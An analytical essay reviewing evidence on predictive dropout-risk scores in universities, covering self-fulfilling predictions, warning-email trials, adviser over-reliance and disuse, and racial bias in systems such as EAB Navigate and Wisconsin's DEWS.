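*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to stop overtreating dying cancer patients. It gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They then die even sooner, which makes the model better at separating short from long survival. A university that gave tutoring only to students who were likely to pass would risk withholding it from the students it would help most.

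The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Its measure of accuracy is AUROC, which reflects how well a model ranks people by risk. If a university that had helped none of its struggling students starts contacting those at high risk, a rise in AUROC means that the contact did harm, and a fall means that it helped. Suppose half of the students have a 40 per cent risk of leaving, half have a 10 per cent risk, and the model ranks them correctly. The AUROC is 0.70. If help cuts the 40 per cent risk to 25 per cent, the AUROC falls to 0.63. If the flags discourage students and that risk rises to 50 per cent, the AUROC rises to 0.74.

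They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, then either they treated nobody differently or the different treatment had no effect. So in this simple case, a vendor whose scores stayed perfectly calibrated after launch has shown that its flags did not change outcomes. (The students in the first example don't contradict this, because their score of 40 was wrong to begin with.) Real universities already give most students some advising, so a change in AUROC can't show whether a system helped or harmed their students. These results are still a good reason not to treat a stable AUROC as proof of safety, or a falling one as proof of failure.

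### Staff who expect less

Lecturers might give up on a student with a red light, but the evidence for this comes mostly from research on stereotypes in schools, not on risk scores. *The Long-Term Effects of Teachers' Gender Stereotypes* (2022) sets out a model in which pupils judge their own ability partly by their teachers' assessments. If teachers underrate girls, for example, girls come to underrate themselves and put less into their education, which seems to confirm the stereotype. The study also finds that such stereotypes affect who later drops out of high school. A risk score may have less influence than a belief a teacher has held for years, or it may have more because it looks objective.

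A risk score can help cause the outcome it predicts even if staff never mention it. *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study of how machine learning is used in education, warns that students notice when staff treat them differently, even if nobody calls them "at risk".

A score can't lower anyone's expectations unless they believe it. *Gates Foundation's College Advising Initiative Had Little Impact on Students* (Wan, 2019) reports that advisers at Montgomery County Community College, one of the three colleges in the iPASS trial, disagreed with software that flagged students who had high grades and were close to graduating. Lower expectations and steering are plausible effects of a risk score, and they may fall unevenly by race, but no university study seems to have shown that a score caused them and that students left as a result.

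### Telling students: the Marist experiment

The most direct evidence concerns labels that discourage the students themselves. Marist College in New York State led a project that built on Purdue's Course Signals. *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students* (Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted a model to Marist's records and tried it in 2012 at two community colleges and two historically Black universities.

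The researchers divided courses, with 3,176 students in all, into three groups. In two of the groups, instructors got a list of at-risk students a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the term, and emailed those they thought were struggling. One suggested line was "I am becoming worried about your ability to complete this class successfully". Some courses also gave them access to an online support site with study materials and a student mentor. Students in the third group, the control, got no message.

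| At-risk students, both terms | Warning | Warning and support site | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the grade comparison | 277 | 254 | 165 |
| Average final grade | 70.8 | 71.1 | 66.3 |
| Withdrew from the course | 25.6% (both warned groups together) | | 14.1% |

The support site made no difference, so the warning itself probably accounts for any effect. The warning seems to have raised grades and made students more likely to drop the course.

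Both findings are less reliable than they look. The paper gives the same withdrawal rates, 25.6 and 14.1 per cent, for the whole year and for the autumn term alone. The yearly and autumn figures can't both be right, because the spring rates were lower, at 20.9 and 13 per cent. The true gap for the year is probably between 8 and 11.5 percentage points.

A bigger problem with the comparison is how the researchers chose the groups. One message was enough to put a student in the warned group, but they picked the control students by their average risk across all three lists. A student who withdrew in week five may never have appeared on the later lists. If so, the control group is missing some of its early withdrawals, and the measured gap between the groups is too wide. This would be similar to the mistake at Purdue, where students had to stay long enough to be counted.

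Withdrawals may also have inflated the average grade, since students who withdraw normally get no final grade. If the extra withdrawals all came from the bottom of the class, they alone would account for about three points of the 4.6-point gain. They probably didn't all come from the bottom, but they may well explain some of the gain.

Students can also drop a course without leaving university. At Marist, a student who withdrew in the first half of term got a W on the transcript instead of the F given for withdrawing later, so leaving early could be sensible. Jayaprakash and colleagues couldn't check the timing properly because the colleges had reported it inconsistently. They worried that some students who were never in danger of failing had withdrawn out of fear, and they noted that the model raised many more false alarms at the partner colleges than at Marist. They had tried to guard against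 this by having instructors review every message before sending it.

The closest counter-evidence is a study of 6,716 students in 18 courses at Oklahoma State University, described in On EdTech's *Early Alerts and Unintended Consequences*. Sections whose instructors used alerts had fewer withdrawals and better grades than other sections of the same courses. On EdTech calls these findings solid, but the instructors chose whether to use alerts, and those who did may have been more attentive teachers.

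The same newsletter describes a dissertation from the City University of New York, in which students who were flagged and got no help had the highest risk of dropping out. Its author concluded that students take a flag partly as a sign that college isn't for them. That may be true, but the comparison has the same selection bias as Civitas's 8.2-point gap, and control variables are unlikely to remove it.

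### Later trials of warning emails

Randomised trials avoid these problems, and they have mostly found little effect in either direction. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant one, run at a German university in 2018 and 2019. Warning emails to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out had no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and engineering, signed up for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students didn't respond. In more tightly structured programmes, the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

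That last finding comes closest to evidence from a randomised trial that a warning can cause students to leave. It deserves caution because it is one of several subgroup results. The trial's entry in a public registry (Berens 2025, *FragSte*) dates from almost six years after the trial ended, so it can't show which subgroups the researchers originally planned to examine. The planned sample was 1,600 students. If about 30 per cent of such students leave, a trial of that size would reliably detect only a change of six percentage points or more.

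In a smaller German study, *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance* (2021), Massing, Reckmann and colleagues emailed warnings to students in a statistics course who had a low predicted chance of passing the exam. They found a small benefit, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure that the emails helped.

Universities can also contact students without mentioning the risk. Agasisti, Cannistrà and Paganoni (2026), in *Nudging communication for students at risk*, studied 2,000 first-year engineering students at Politecnico di Milano whose predicted risk of dropping out was between 25 and 90 per cent. Every student was invited to free tutoring in one of three wordings, chosen at random. Only the wording that described how tutoring had helped "students like you who have encountered difficulties in their first exams" raised sign-ups, by about two percentage points from a base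 of roughly 5 per cent, and the evidence for that increase is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.1). A reminder that a degree pays off later did not raise sign-ups, and Agasisti and colleagues suspect that it made struggling students anxious.

In British trials, emails that pointed students with poor attendance to wellbeing services had no measurable effect on their later engagement, according to Times Higher Education's *Student well-being ‘nudges’ have ‘no measurable impact’*. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a more encouraging result from a large trial by Hall and colleagues. Among students whose predicted chance of completing was between 31 and 40 per cent, those who got motivational contact had significantly higher retention. If that finding is right, the predictions helped to prevent the outcome they forecast.

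Bad news doesn't always discourage students. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compared students who narrowly failed an exam at the first attempt with students who narrowly passed. Those who failed were less likely to drop out over the next two years, perhaps because the shock made them change how they studied or look for help. But a forecast based partly on age or family income gives students much less to act on than a failed exam, which reflects something they did and has a fairly clear remedy.

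None of these emails seems to have given students a numerical risk estimate, so the trials are weak evidence about the effect of a dashboard that shows a student a 70 per cent chance of failing. Wording may matter too. In *Messaging Matters When Using Early-Alert Systems*, an administrator told New America that the college had used the word "probation" in messages about financial aid without much thought, and that it had put students off. The evidence shows that warnings change what students do, including how many courses they take. The evidence on whether warnings make students leave university is much weaker, and any average effect of a mild email is probably small.

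### Getting likely leavers out before the count

In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, wanted 20 to 25 new students to leave by 25 September. On that date the university counted its entering class for the retention figure it reported to the federal government. *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, the student newspaper's investigation as reprinted by the free-speech organisation FIRE, quotes his email to the provost: "This one thing will boost our retention 4-5%."

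The tool was a survey that new students filled in during orientation. Its introduction described it as a way for students to discover more about themselves, with no wrong answers. The night before students took it, the dean objected that using it to choose whom to dismiss would be unethical. An associate provost wrote that the university couldn't dismiss students merely because it thought they wouldn't succeed.

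The plan could raise the retention rate without keeping any more students. In a hypothetical class of 500 where 100 will leave, retention is 80 per cent. If 25 of the 100 leave before the count, the class shrinks to 475, of whom 400 return, and retention becomes 84.2 per cent. If five of the 25 would have stayed, retention still rises to 83.2 per cent, but those five have lost their places because of a prediction that nobody can now prove wrong.

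Greg Murry, who ran the first-year programme, raised this point when Newman asked him for names. According to Murry, Newman replied that there would be "some collateral damage" and that staff had to stop thinking of students as "cuddly bunnies" and drown them. The university extended the deadline to 2 October, but staff supplied no names and the plan failed.

Newman denied that he had meant to "kick out" students for doing badly. He told the Washington Post that the plan was to help them succeed, possibly somewhere else, Higher Ed Dive reported. Marketplace (2016) described the plan as an invitation to leave early with a refund. After the story broke, the university fired two faculty members and then reinstated them, and the faculty voted 87 to 3 to ask Newman to resign, according to Associated Press' *The Latest* (2016). He had left office by the end of February.

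The case shows an attempt to push students out based on a prediction, and a financial and reputational motive that many universities share. No student left under the plan, so the case is not evidence of an effect. The survey also wasn't an early-warning system, though a risk score would have suited that purpose better.

Universities could also withdraw effort for good reasons. Agasisti and colleagues left students with a predicted risk above 90 per cent out of their main trial, because a pilot had found that emailing them had no effect and they had probably already decided to leave. That is reasonable for one experiment, but as a permanent rule it would prevent anyone from learning whether a better offer could keep these students. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem in hospitals. If doctors refuse a form of life support to patients with less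 than a 10 per cent chance of survival, they may not notice if the treatment improves enough to save some of them.

A college can also push students out by accident. Wan writes that the registration hold at Montgomery County Community College, which probably left students with fewer credits, may have led some not to register at all.

### Why a university's own records can't settle it

As with the benefit of help, a university can't see how a flagged student would have done without the flag. It also can't compare that student with an unflagged one who has the same records, because the model calculates scores from the records and would score both the same. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as a cause in its own right, which carries part of the records' influence on the outcome. If the model and threshold stay fixed, the records alone aren't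 enough to separate the prediction's effect from everything else that made the student likely to leave.

Comparing the years before and after the system was introduced would have the same problem as at Georgia State, where much else changed too. Wisconsin's cut-off method is better, but it covers only students near the threshold.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomises the people who use the predictions. A university would score every student but show the scores only to advisers chosen by lottery. A second lottery could decide which of those advisers' students also get a warning. Comparing advisers with and without the scores would show the net effect of staff knowing them, including any extra help and any lowered expectations. Comparing warned students with the same advisers' other students would show the effect of the warning.

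The trial would need about 3,800 flagged students in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in departures from 30 to 33 per cent, and more if students with the same adviser tend to have similar outcomes. Few universities have that many flagged students, so several would have to take part.

A developer could also refit the model using only the students whose scores stayed hidden, because the flags would not have affected their outcomes. The new model would then estimate a student's risk of leaving without intervention, and it would no longer stop flagging the students a programme was helping because the programme had worked.

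## How advisers use the scores

A trial that hid the scores from some advisers would show whether seeing the scores changes what happens to students, but not why. If it found no effect, the advisers might have ignored accurate scores or followed inaccurate ones, or their help might not have worked.

### Over-reliance and disuse

Over-reliance is when advisers follow a score even though what they know about the student should overrule it. Suppose Ruth tells her adviser that she can't pay next term's fees, and the adviser does nothing because the system shows a green light. Disuse means ignoring a score that is better than one's own judgement. The adviser might, for example, dismiss a red light based on two missing essays after a cheerful chat with Ruth.

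To measure either mistake, a researcher has to know what the adviser would have decided without the score. One way is to give advisers the files of past students, from the years before the system existed, and ask which of them needed a call. The researcher then reveals the scores and asks again. An adviser's results for 200 files might look like this:

| Who was right at first | Files | Adviser right without the score | Adviser right with the score |
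|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Only the adviser | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Only the score | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 144 |

The adviser gave up a correct judgement for a wrong score in 12 of 30 cases, an over-reliance rate of 40 per cent. The adviser kept a wrong judgement despite a correct score in 24 of 40 cases, a disuse rate of 60 per cent. A university that looked only at the totals would see a small improvement, from 140 correct judgements to 144. But following the score every time would have given 150, and always knowing whether the adviser or the score was right would have given 180.

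Calling a score "right" or "wrong" is crude, because a student given a 30 per cent risk of leaving may leave even if the score was accurate. A cleaner test would add a fact the model lacks, such as an offer from another university, to randomly chosen student files. Researchers could then see whether advisers let the added fact outweigh the score, but because the fact is invented, they would have no real outcome to check the advisers' decisions against.

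No published field study seems to have measured over-reliance among university advisers in either of these ways. The available evidence comes from a study of advisers' logs, several sets of interviews, and experiments with people in other jobs.

### What the Georgia State advisers knew

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines the advisers who worked with the MAAPS treatment group at Georgia State, the only university in that trial with a significant gain in graduation. Five advisers, three at a time, worked with 520 students over four years. They logged 5,269 meetings, about ten per student, and recorded what they did on a checklist of 20 interventions, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 comments. The advisers could see a risk rating in EAB's Navigate software, but the students couldn't.

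Schechtman and colleagues asked whether the advisers used knowledge that an algorithm lacked. They call an intervention "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of such knowledge, and that knowledge is why it helps this student more than it would help others. Recommending an easy course to everybody would raise grades but wouldn't count, because it takes no judgement.

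Researchers have proved that records of actions and outcomes can't show whether advisers predicted a student's outcome or helped cause it. Suppose students whom advisers warn about their progress go on to get lower grades than similar students. The advisers may have spotted trouble that the software missed, or the warnings may have discouraged the students, and the records could look the same either way.

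So they tested a weaker condition. If $A$ is the intervention, $Y$ the student's later outcome and $X$ the data available to an algorithm, the test looks for evidence against

$$A \perp Y \mid X$$

which means that among students with the same data, knowing who got the intervention says nothing about who did well. The researchers paired students with nearly identical data and tossed a virtual coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the interventions the two had received. They did this many times. If the interventions match the outcomes better in the real records than in almost all the shuffled ones, the advisers' choices contain information that the data lack, or the interventions themselves changed the outcomes, or both.

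After dropping students with missing data, Schechtman and colleagues had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 interventions passed:

| Intervention | Outcome | Students who got it did | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | better | 0.040 |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Same | worse | 0.040 |
| Correcting the schedule | Same | worse | 0.050 |
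| Warning about progress towards the degree | Same | worse | 0.050 |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolled the next term | better | 0.040 |

These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned logs, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted with knowledge the algorithm lacked.

According to the comments, one adviser looked for classrooms close together because a student's health condition made walking difficult. Another tried to find inspiring classes for a student who had enrolled under pressure from their father. Three of the interventions were associated with worse grades, and the comments suggest this was because advisers often used them with students who had missed meetings, failed exams or had nowhere permanent to live.

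The two-in-three figure is much less reliable than the comments. It counts every use of an intervention that passed the 0.05 cut-off, whether or not the adviser thought about that particular case. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, and a student who comes in to discuss next term's classes probably intends to enrol anyway. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off, since two interventions passed narrowly and career counselling missed it at 0.053.

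The more serious problem is what the test treated as the algorithm's data. These were the students' characteristics when they entered, such as school grades and test scores, because the method couldn't handle records that change from term to term. A real early-warning system would have seen the students' university grades as well. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor results would therefore look as if they had special knowledge, even though the software had the same results. Similarly, by far the most common reason advisers gave for telling a student to make an appointment was that the student had missed one or never booked, which advising software can easily record. So compared with an up-to-date system, the share is probably lower than two in three. (The test is also poor at detecting rare interventions, which pushes the other way.)

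Schechtman and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but doesn't prove it. They also had no access to the risk ratings the advisers saw, so they couldn't measure how much the advisers relied on them. An adviser may show excellent judgement during a meeting and still rely too heavily on the rating when deciding whom to call first. The logs show that these advisers knew a great deal about their students, which they would need to overrule a score. It is unknown whether they did overrule scores and, if so, whether they were right to.

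### Advisers who don't believe the scores

Interviews with advisers point to disuse more than over-reliance. Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, drew on interviews from 2016 and early 2017 at nine public colleges that were considering, setting up or already using predictive software. They classified the 58 people who expressed a clear opinion:

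| Role | Supportive | Mixed | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Staff running the project | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Advisers and other users | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The only two intended users who were supportive worked at colleges that were still setting up the software, so they had heard presentations about it but hadn't used it. At colleges already using it, 14 of 25 people were critical, compared with 6 of 26 at colleges still setting it up. Klempin and colleagues interpret this as excitement giving way to discouragement. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't follow the same people over time, and only three of the colleges were using the software. Those three may have bought worse products or introduced them badly.

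Advisers mostly complained that the scores didn't fit students they knew. One described a student with a 3.9 grade average who was rated at high risk of not graduating, and another with a 2.1 who was rated low risk but couldn't pass a class in their major. He suspected that the model gave a lot of weight to general courses the second student had passed, but he couldn't check, and he concluded that the rating "does not matter". In a focus group at a university using the software, an adviser said the software "doesn't have common sense".

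Advisers at Montgomery County Community College disputed flags on students with high grades. According to MDRC's *Studying Enhancements to Colleges' iPASS Practices*, the 2019 report on the iPASS trial, some of the flagged students had already earned a degree and were just taking extra classes. Staff found this out only when the students came in, annoyed that a hold had stopped them from registering. In the second semester, the college dropped the risk score and based the required meetings on students' first-semester results. At the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, a software error gave many students the wrong score. Advisers there became reluctant to rely on the scores and used grades and conversations with students instead.

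Other colleges have had similar trouble. For *Advising the whole student*, Jones (2018) interviewed professional advisers at a public university who had rejected new advising tools with predictive features. Wan writes that Tallahassee Community College in Florida was on its third alert system by 2019, after lecturers "hated" the earlier ones.

Ignoring a bad score is good judgement, so not all of this counts as disuse. The advisers at Charlotte were clearly right to be wary. Montgomery is harder to judge. Its software estimated the chance that a student wouldn't return the next semester, and a student who already has a degree may well not return, so the score could have been accurate but useless to an adviser. The student with the 3.9 average might have been about to transfer or have run out of money. A staff member at one community college told Klempin and colleagues that the vendor's standard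 model counted students who left after a year as failures, when many had moved to a four-year university as planned.

None of these studies compared the flags that advisers rejected with what the students went on to do, so nobody can tell how often the advisers were right. A university could easily make that comparison from its own records if it kept track of which flags its advisers rejected.

Some advisers also ignored scores because they didn't know what to do with them. Fifteen of the 58 people in Klempin and colleagues' study wanted more training, and one adviser at a university that was setting up the software asked, "So how do you address that risk factor?" *Redesigning Advising With the Help of Technology* (Kalamkarian, Boynton and Lopez, 2018) found that advisers at the three iPASS colleges struggled to talk about risk without discouraging students. An adviser who can't explain a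 score or act on it loses little by ignoring it, even if it is accurate.

### Experiments in other fields

Experiments on algorithmic advice, several of which Schechtman and colleagues review, have mostly involved people who aren't advisers or teachers. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found that people tend to blend an algorithm's recommendation with their own judgement, and that they give the algorithm too much weight when they have important information that it lacks and too little otherwise.

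An adviser who always settles halfway between their own estimate and the model's can rely on the model too much with one student and too little with another. For example, the adviser knows that one student has just lost a job and puts the risk of leaving at 70 per cent, while the model, which has no data on the job, gives 30. The adviser doesn't know a second student and guesses 30 per cent, while the model gives 70 because its data include a term of bad grades. The right figure is about 70 for both students, but the adviser settles on 50 each time. Telling advisers to trust the software more would improve the estimate for the second student but worsen it for the first, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse.

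Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2024) found that people rely on algorithms more when the algorithms do better than people on average and when people have to decide quickly. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019), people followed risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail were more likely to override a low-risk score for a Black defendant than for a white one. By contrast, staff who screened calls about child abuse narrowed racial gaps by adjusting how they responded to an algorithm's scores.

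The finding on blending probably carries over best to universities. It depends only on people knowing things the algorithm doesn't, and the Georgia State comments contain many examples. The effect of time pressure should carry over too. The results for judges apply less well, because a bail decision is hard to reverse, while an adviser can phone a student, learn more and reconsider. They are more relevant when an adviser steers a student away from a major, which the student may not be able to undo.

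Many of these experiments use volunteers recruited online, and results from these volunteers probably carry over to advisers least well. Schechtman and colleagues point out that they lack a professional's knowledge of the cases. They therefore have less reason to overrule a score. An experienced adviser might be less likely than they are to over-rely on scores, and more likely to ignore good ones.

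In *AdvisorX* (2025), eight advisers at one institution tried an AI assistant that drafted replies to invented student queries. Using it eased some of their concerns, but they still wanted to answer urgent or emotional messages themselves, however accurate the drafts were. The study didn't look at how advisers judge risk, and it was too small to show how advisers in general behave. Still, it suggests that better accuracy alone wouldn't make advisers hand over decisions.

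### Why "a human makes the decision" is a weak safeguard

Leaving the decision to an adviser protects students if the adviser has the time and information to disagree with the risk score. Many advisers have neither, so a university doesn't fully answer worries about the scores by pointing out that a person decides.

Georgia State's MAAPS advisers had about 150 students each, and its ordinary advisers had 300. An administrator at one of the community colleges Klempin and colleagues studied described caseloads of 400 to 600. Kalamkarian and colleagues reported caseloads of more than 700 at some less selective colleges, and the Community College Research Center reported in 2020 that some advisers had as many as 1,200 students.

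An adviser who can spend 700 hours a year in meetings has four hours and 40 minutes for each of 150 students, two hours and 20 minutes for each of 300, or 35 minutes for each of 1,200. The meeting that Montgomery required in the trial was meant to take 45 minutes. An adviser with 1,200 students will spend most of the available time on course registration and learn little else about them, so he or she will rarely have other information to weigh against the score. The adviser will also have to decide quickly, and people rely on algorithms most when they are short of time.

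Hidden models cause a different problem, which affects careful and careless advisers equally. To know whether to overrule a score, an adviser has to know what it already includes. Ruth's missing essays have already raised her score from 20 to 36 per cent. If her adviser notices the missing essays, doesn't realise the score includes them, and raises her odds of leaving by the same factor again, the adviser will put her risk at about 55 per cent. The adviser could also make the reverse mistake and assume the score includes her work shifts when it doesn't.

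Montgomery's model was proprietary, and its list of variables wasn't public. Eight of the people Klempin and colleagues interviewed said they didn't understand how the software calculated its predictions. One adviser said that when thinking about it, "my head wants to explode".

Human review also tends to cover only the students the software flags. In the example of 1,000 students, the system flags 200 but misses 100 of the 200 who will leave. An adviser who reviews every flag with perfect judgement can clear the 100 false alarms, but won't see the missed students unless they come in on their own or a lecturer raises a concern. Otherwise, those students go without review solely because the software didn't flag them.

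Even for students on the list, the review may come too late. At Montgomery, the college placed a registration hold on students it had chosen by score, and advisers reviewed them only afterwards. The advisers did recognise the mistaken flags, but by then the students had lost time because of the hold.

A score can also weaken an adviser's sense of responsibility. Klempin and colleagues argue that staff who steer a student out of a major because of the student's background and school grades have to answer for their own preconceptions. If a risk score supports their decision, they can attribute it to a seemingly objective calculation instead of explaining it. Advisers may also have more explaining to do when they wrongly overrule a score than when they wrongly follow one, though nobody seems to have studied how universities treat these two mistakes.

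Advisers at Georgia State worked in much better conditions. They had small caseloads, met each student about ten times in four years, and wrote down what they learned. If advisers' judgement can correct risk scores at any university, it should do so there. Schechtman and colleagues warn that a university that buys the software to save on staff, or pressures its advisers to follow the scores, is unlikely to get the same results.

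Giving advisers a reason for each flag costs less than hiring more advisers. When Montgomery gave up its risk score, it required a second meeting for students who had got a D or an F or had withdrawn from a class. The first group of students also had to come in if their average was 3.0 or lower. The rule was probably a cruder predictor than the model, but the adviser knew exactly why the student was there and could judge whether the reason still applied.

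## Who is wrongly flagged and who is missed

Unlike a rule based on Ds and Fs, a risk score may treat two students with the same grades differently. In 2021 it emerged that several large American universities were using scores that could rate a Black student as a higher risk than a white student with the same record, because the model used race as an input.

### Race in Navigate

The scores came from Navigate, the EAB software that Georgia State's advisers also used. Todd Feathers investigated it for The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, and reported that more than 500 universities were using its risk scores. EAB fitted each university's model to its own past students, using from two to more than ten years of outcomes. Feathers obtained documents describing the models and, from four large public universities, totals of how the software had rated their students.

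At Texas A&M, the University of Houston, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, the software rated Black students high risk at about two to four times the rate of white students, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). Nearly all the models Feathers examined included race, and in several cases the documents listed it as a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score.

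Navigate's score estimated how likely a student was to drop out if they stayed in their chosen major. A feature called Major Explorer showed advisers how that risk might fall if the student switched majors. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students into "easier" majors and away from maths and science. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who writes about race and technology, said that advisers were already discouraging Black, Latino and Indigenous students from some majors, and now had "complex" maths to back them up. Nobody seems to have counted the students who changed majors because of a score.

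Ed Venit, an EAB executive, replied that universities chose which variables to use, and that EAB offered race as an option to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action to break the pattern". This defence is weakened by how little the universities knew about the models. Representatives of three of the four universities said they weren't aware of exactly how EAB's models weighed race, and administrators at Texas A&M hadn't known race was in the model at all.

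*Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* reports that Texas A&M removed the scores from its advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race, while Houston made no changes. At Amherst, one professor thought the university had hidden the scores from some users, but another could still see them. EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its customers, who had "differing views" about using it.

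The ratios of two to four compare how often the software flagged each group, not how often it was wrong. If Black students at these universities left more often, for whatever reason, even a very accurate score would have flagged them more often. Counting false alarms requires comparing the flags with what the students later did.

### False alarms in Wisconsin

Feathers and The Markup investigated DEWS, Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools, in 2023. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. These predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and the state had known since 2021 that the system's predictions weren't fair.

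The three-quarters figure is less serious than it sounds, because most of these false alarms come from where the state put the cut-off. A student with a 70 per cent chance of graduating was labelled high-risk but would still probably graduate. The difference by race is a more serious problem.

Abigail Swetz, a spokesperson for the state's education department, denied that DEWS was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she wrote, adding that the education system was systemically racist and that this was why the department needed tools like DEWS. When The Markup sent her its findings and further questions, she replied that the publication had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system but didn't explain what it had misunderstood.

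Her argument holds only if a flag brought students something useful, and schools used the flags in very different ways. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. Sara Croney, a superintendent elsewhere in the state, said the department "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The department's guide for schools didn't mention that DEWS used race as an input.

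Two Black students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote about the label in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Newton, who held three jobs while taking college-level classes, thought the words "high risk" discouraged students who were already struggling. Neither had heard of DEWS before Feathers contacted them, so they were reacting to the idea of the label, and their accounts aren't evidence of how it affected them. Townsend also describes how her counsellor, without using an algorithm, wouldn't recommend advanced classes after her grades slipped. She took two at Newton's urging and enjoyed them.

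Perdomo and colleagues, who studied the same system, worried about the opposite error. They found DEWS more accurate for non-white students than for white ones, but also found that it could give a white student priority over a non-white student who was equally likely to drop out. The scores understated students' chances of graduating. If they did so more for white students, a white student would look riskier than a non-white student with the same true chance of graduating.

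The Markup warned that the system wrongly flagged Black students, while the researchers warned that it failed to flag them. The two warnings are compatible if The Markup's error rate was the share of successful students who were flagged. They are hard to reconcile if it was the share of flags that were wrong, and The Markup's summary doesn't make clear which it was.

### Students wrongly predicted to fail

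The same conflict appears in research on colleges. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade, aged about 15 or 16, in 2002. For those who went on to a four-year college, it predicted who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish school. It tried four kinds of model, using 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and race. All four were right about 77 per cent of the time.

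The table gives results for one of the models, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The last column isn't in the paper but can be roughly calculated from the others.

| Group | Earned a degree | False alarms, as a share of those who earned one | Missed cases, as a share of those who didn't | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | about 26% |
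| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | about 33% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | about 47% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | about 37% |

Among students who went on to graduate, the models were more than three times as likely to predict failure for Hispanic students as for Asian students. Gándara and colleagues concluded that the models were biased against Black and Hispanic students, and several earlier studies they review found the same.

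The model missed about two-thirds of the white students who didn't finish, but only a third of the Black students who didn't. Among the students it predicted wouldn't finish, about half of the white students and a quarter of the Black students earned a degree. It overpredicted degrees mostly for white and Asian students. It predicted a degree for 84 per cent of white students, when 72 per cent earned one, while its prediction of 60 per cent for Black students was close to the actual 56.

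Gándara and colleagues recognise that the consequences depend on how a college uses the prediction. In admissions, a student could lose a place because of a false alarm. In a support programme, a false alarm could bring extra help to students the model is biased against, although staff might also come to think less of them.

The data are a limited guide to current software. The students started college about twenty years ago, and no vendor's system was involved. The models also had no weekly data on students' activity, such as logins and missed assignments.

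### The same score, a different risk

Bird and colleagues instead asked whether Black and white students in Virginia's community colleges who have the same risk score are equally likely to succeed. In addition to the course-completion model, they built one predicting whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race at first.

Bird and colleagues sorted students into narrow bands by their course model score, and in nearly every band the white students did better than the Black students. The model therefore understated Black students' risk. A college that helped everyone below some score would leave out some Black students who needed help more than white students it helped.

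To measure the effect, they simulated flagging the tenth of students with the lowest scores. In the simulation, they then replaced white students near the cut-off with Black students just beyond it, one pair at a time, until the flagged Black and white students had the same success rate. This raised the number of flagged Black students by 23 per cent and cut the number of flagged white students by 14 per cent.

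This simulation probably exaggerates the problem. It compares the average flagged Black student with the average flagged white student, and Black students tend to have lower scores. Suppose the flagged Black students mostly have a 20 per cent chance of success and the flagged white students a 40 per cent chance, and every score is exactly right. The simulation would still show a bias because the averages differ. Comparing students within narrow bands of scores gives better evidence. There, the evidence of bias is clear for the course model but weak for the degree model, whose scores looked fairly well calibrated in the lower and middle ranges, where a college would be looking for students to help.

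Bird and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. Giving the model equal numbers of Black and other students didn't remove it, and neither did fitting separate models for popular courses. Lack of data on individual students mattered more. The bias was more than twice as large among students in their first term, about whom a college knows little, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. The college's records also seemed less informative about Black students' chances in general.

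### How both findings can be true

Gándara and colleagues measured how many successful students the model had wrongly flagged, while Bird and colleagues measured how many students with the same score succeeded. Bird's data provide both measures. The figures are for the course model. A flag means a predicted success rate below 75.4 per cent, except in the last row.

| Course completion model | White | Black |
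|---|---|---|
| Completed the course with a C or better | 79.8% | 69.4% |
| Flagged, among those who didn't | 52% | 60% |
| Flags that were right | 49% | 56% |
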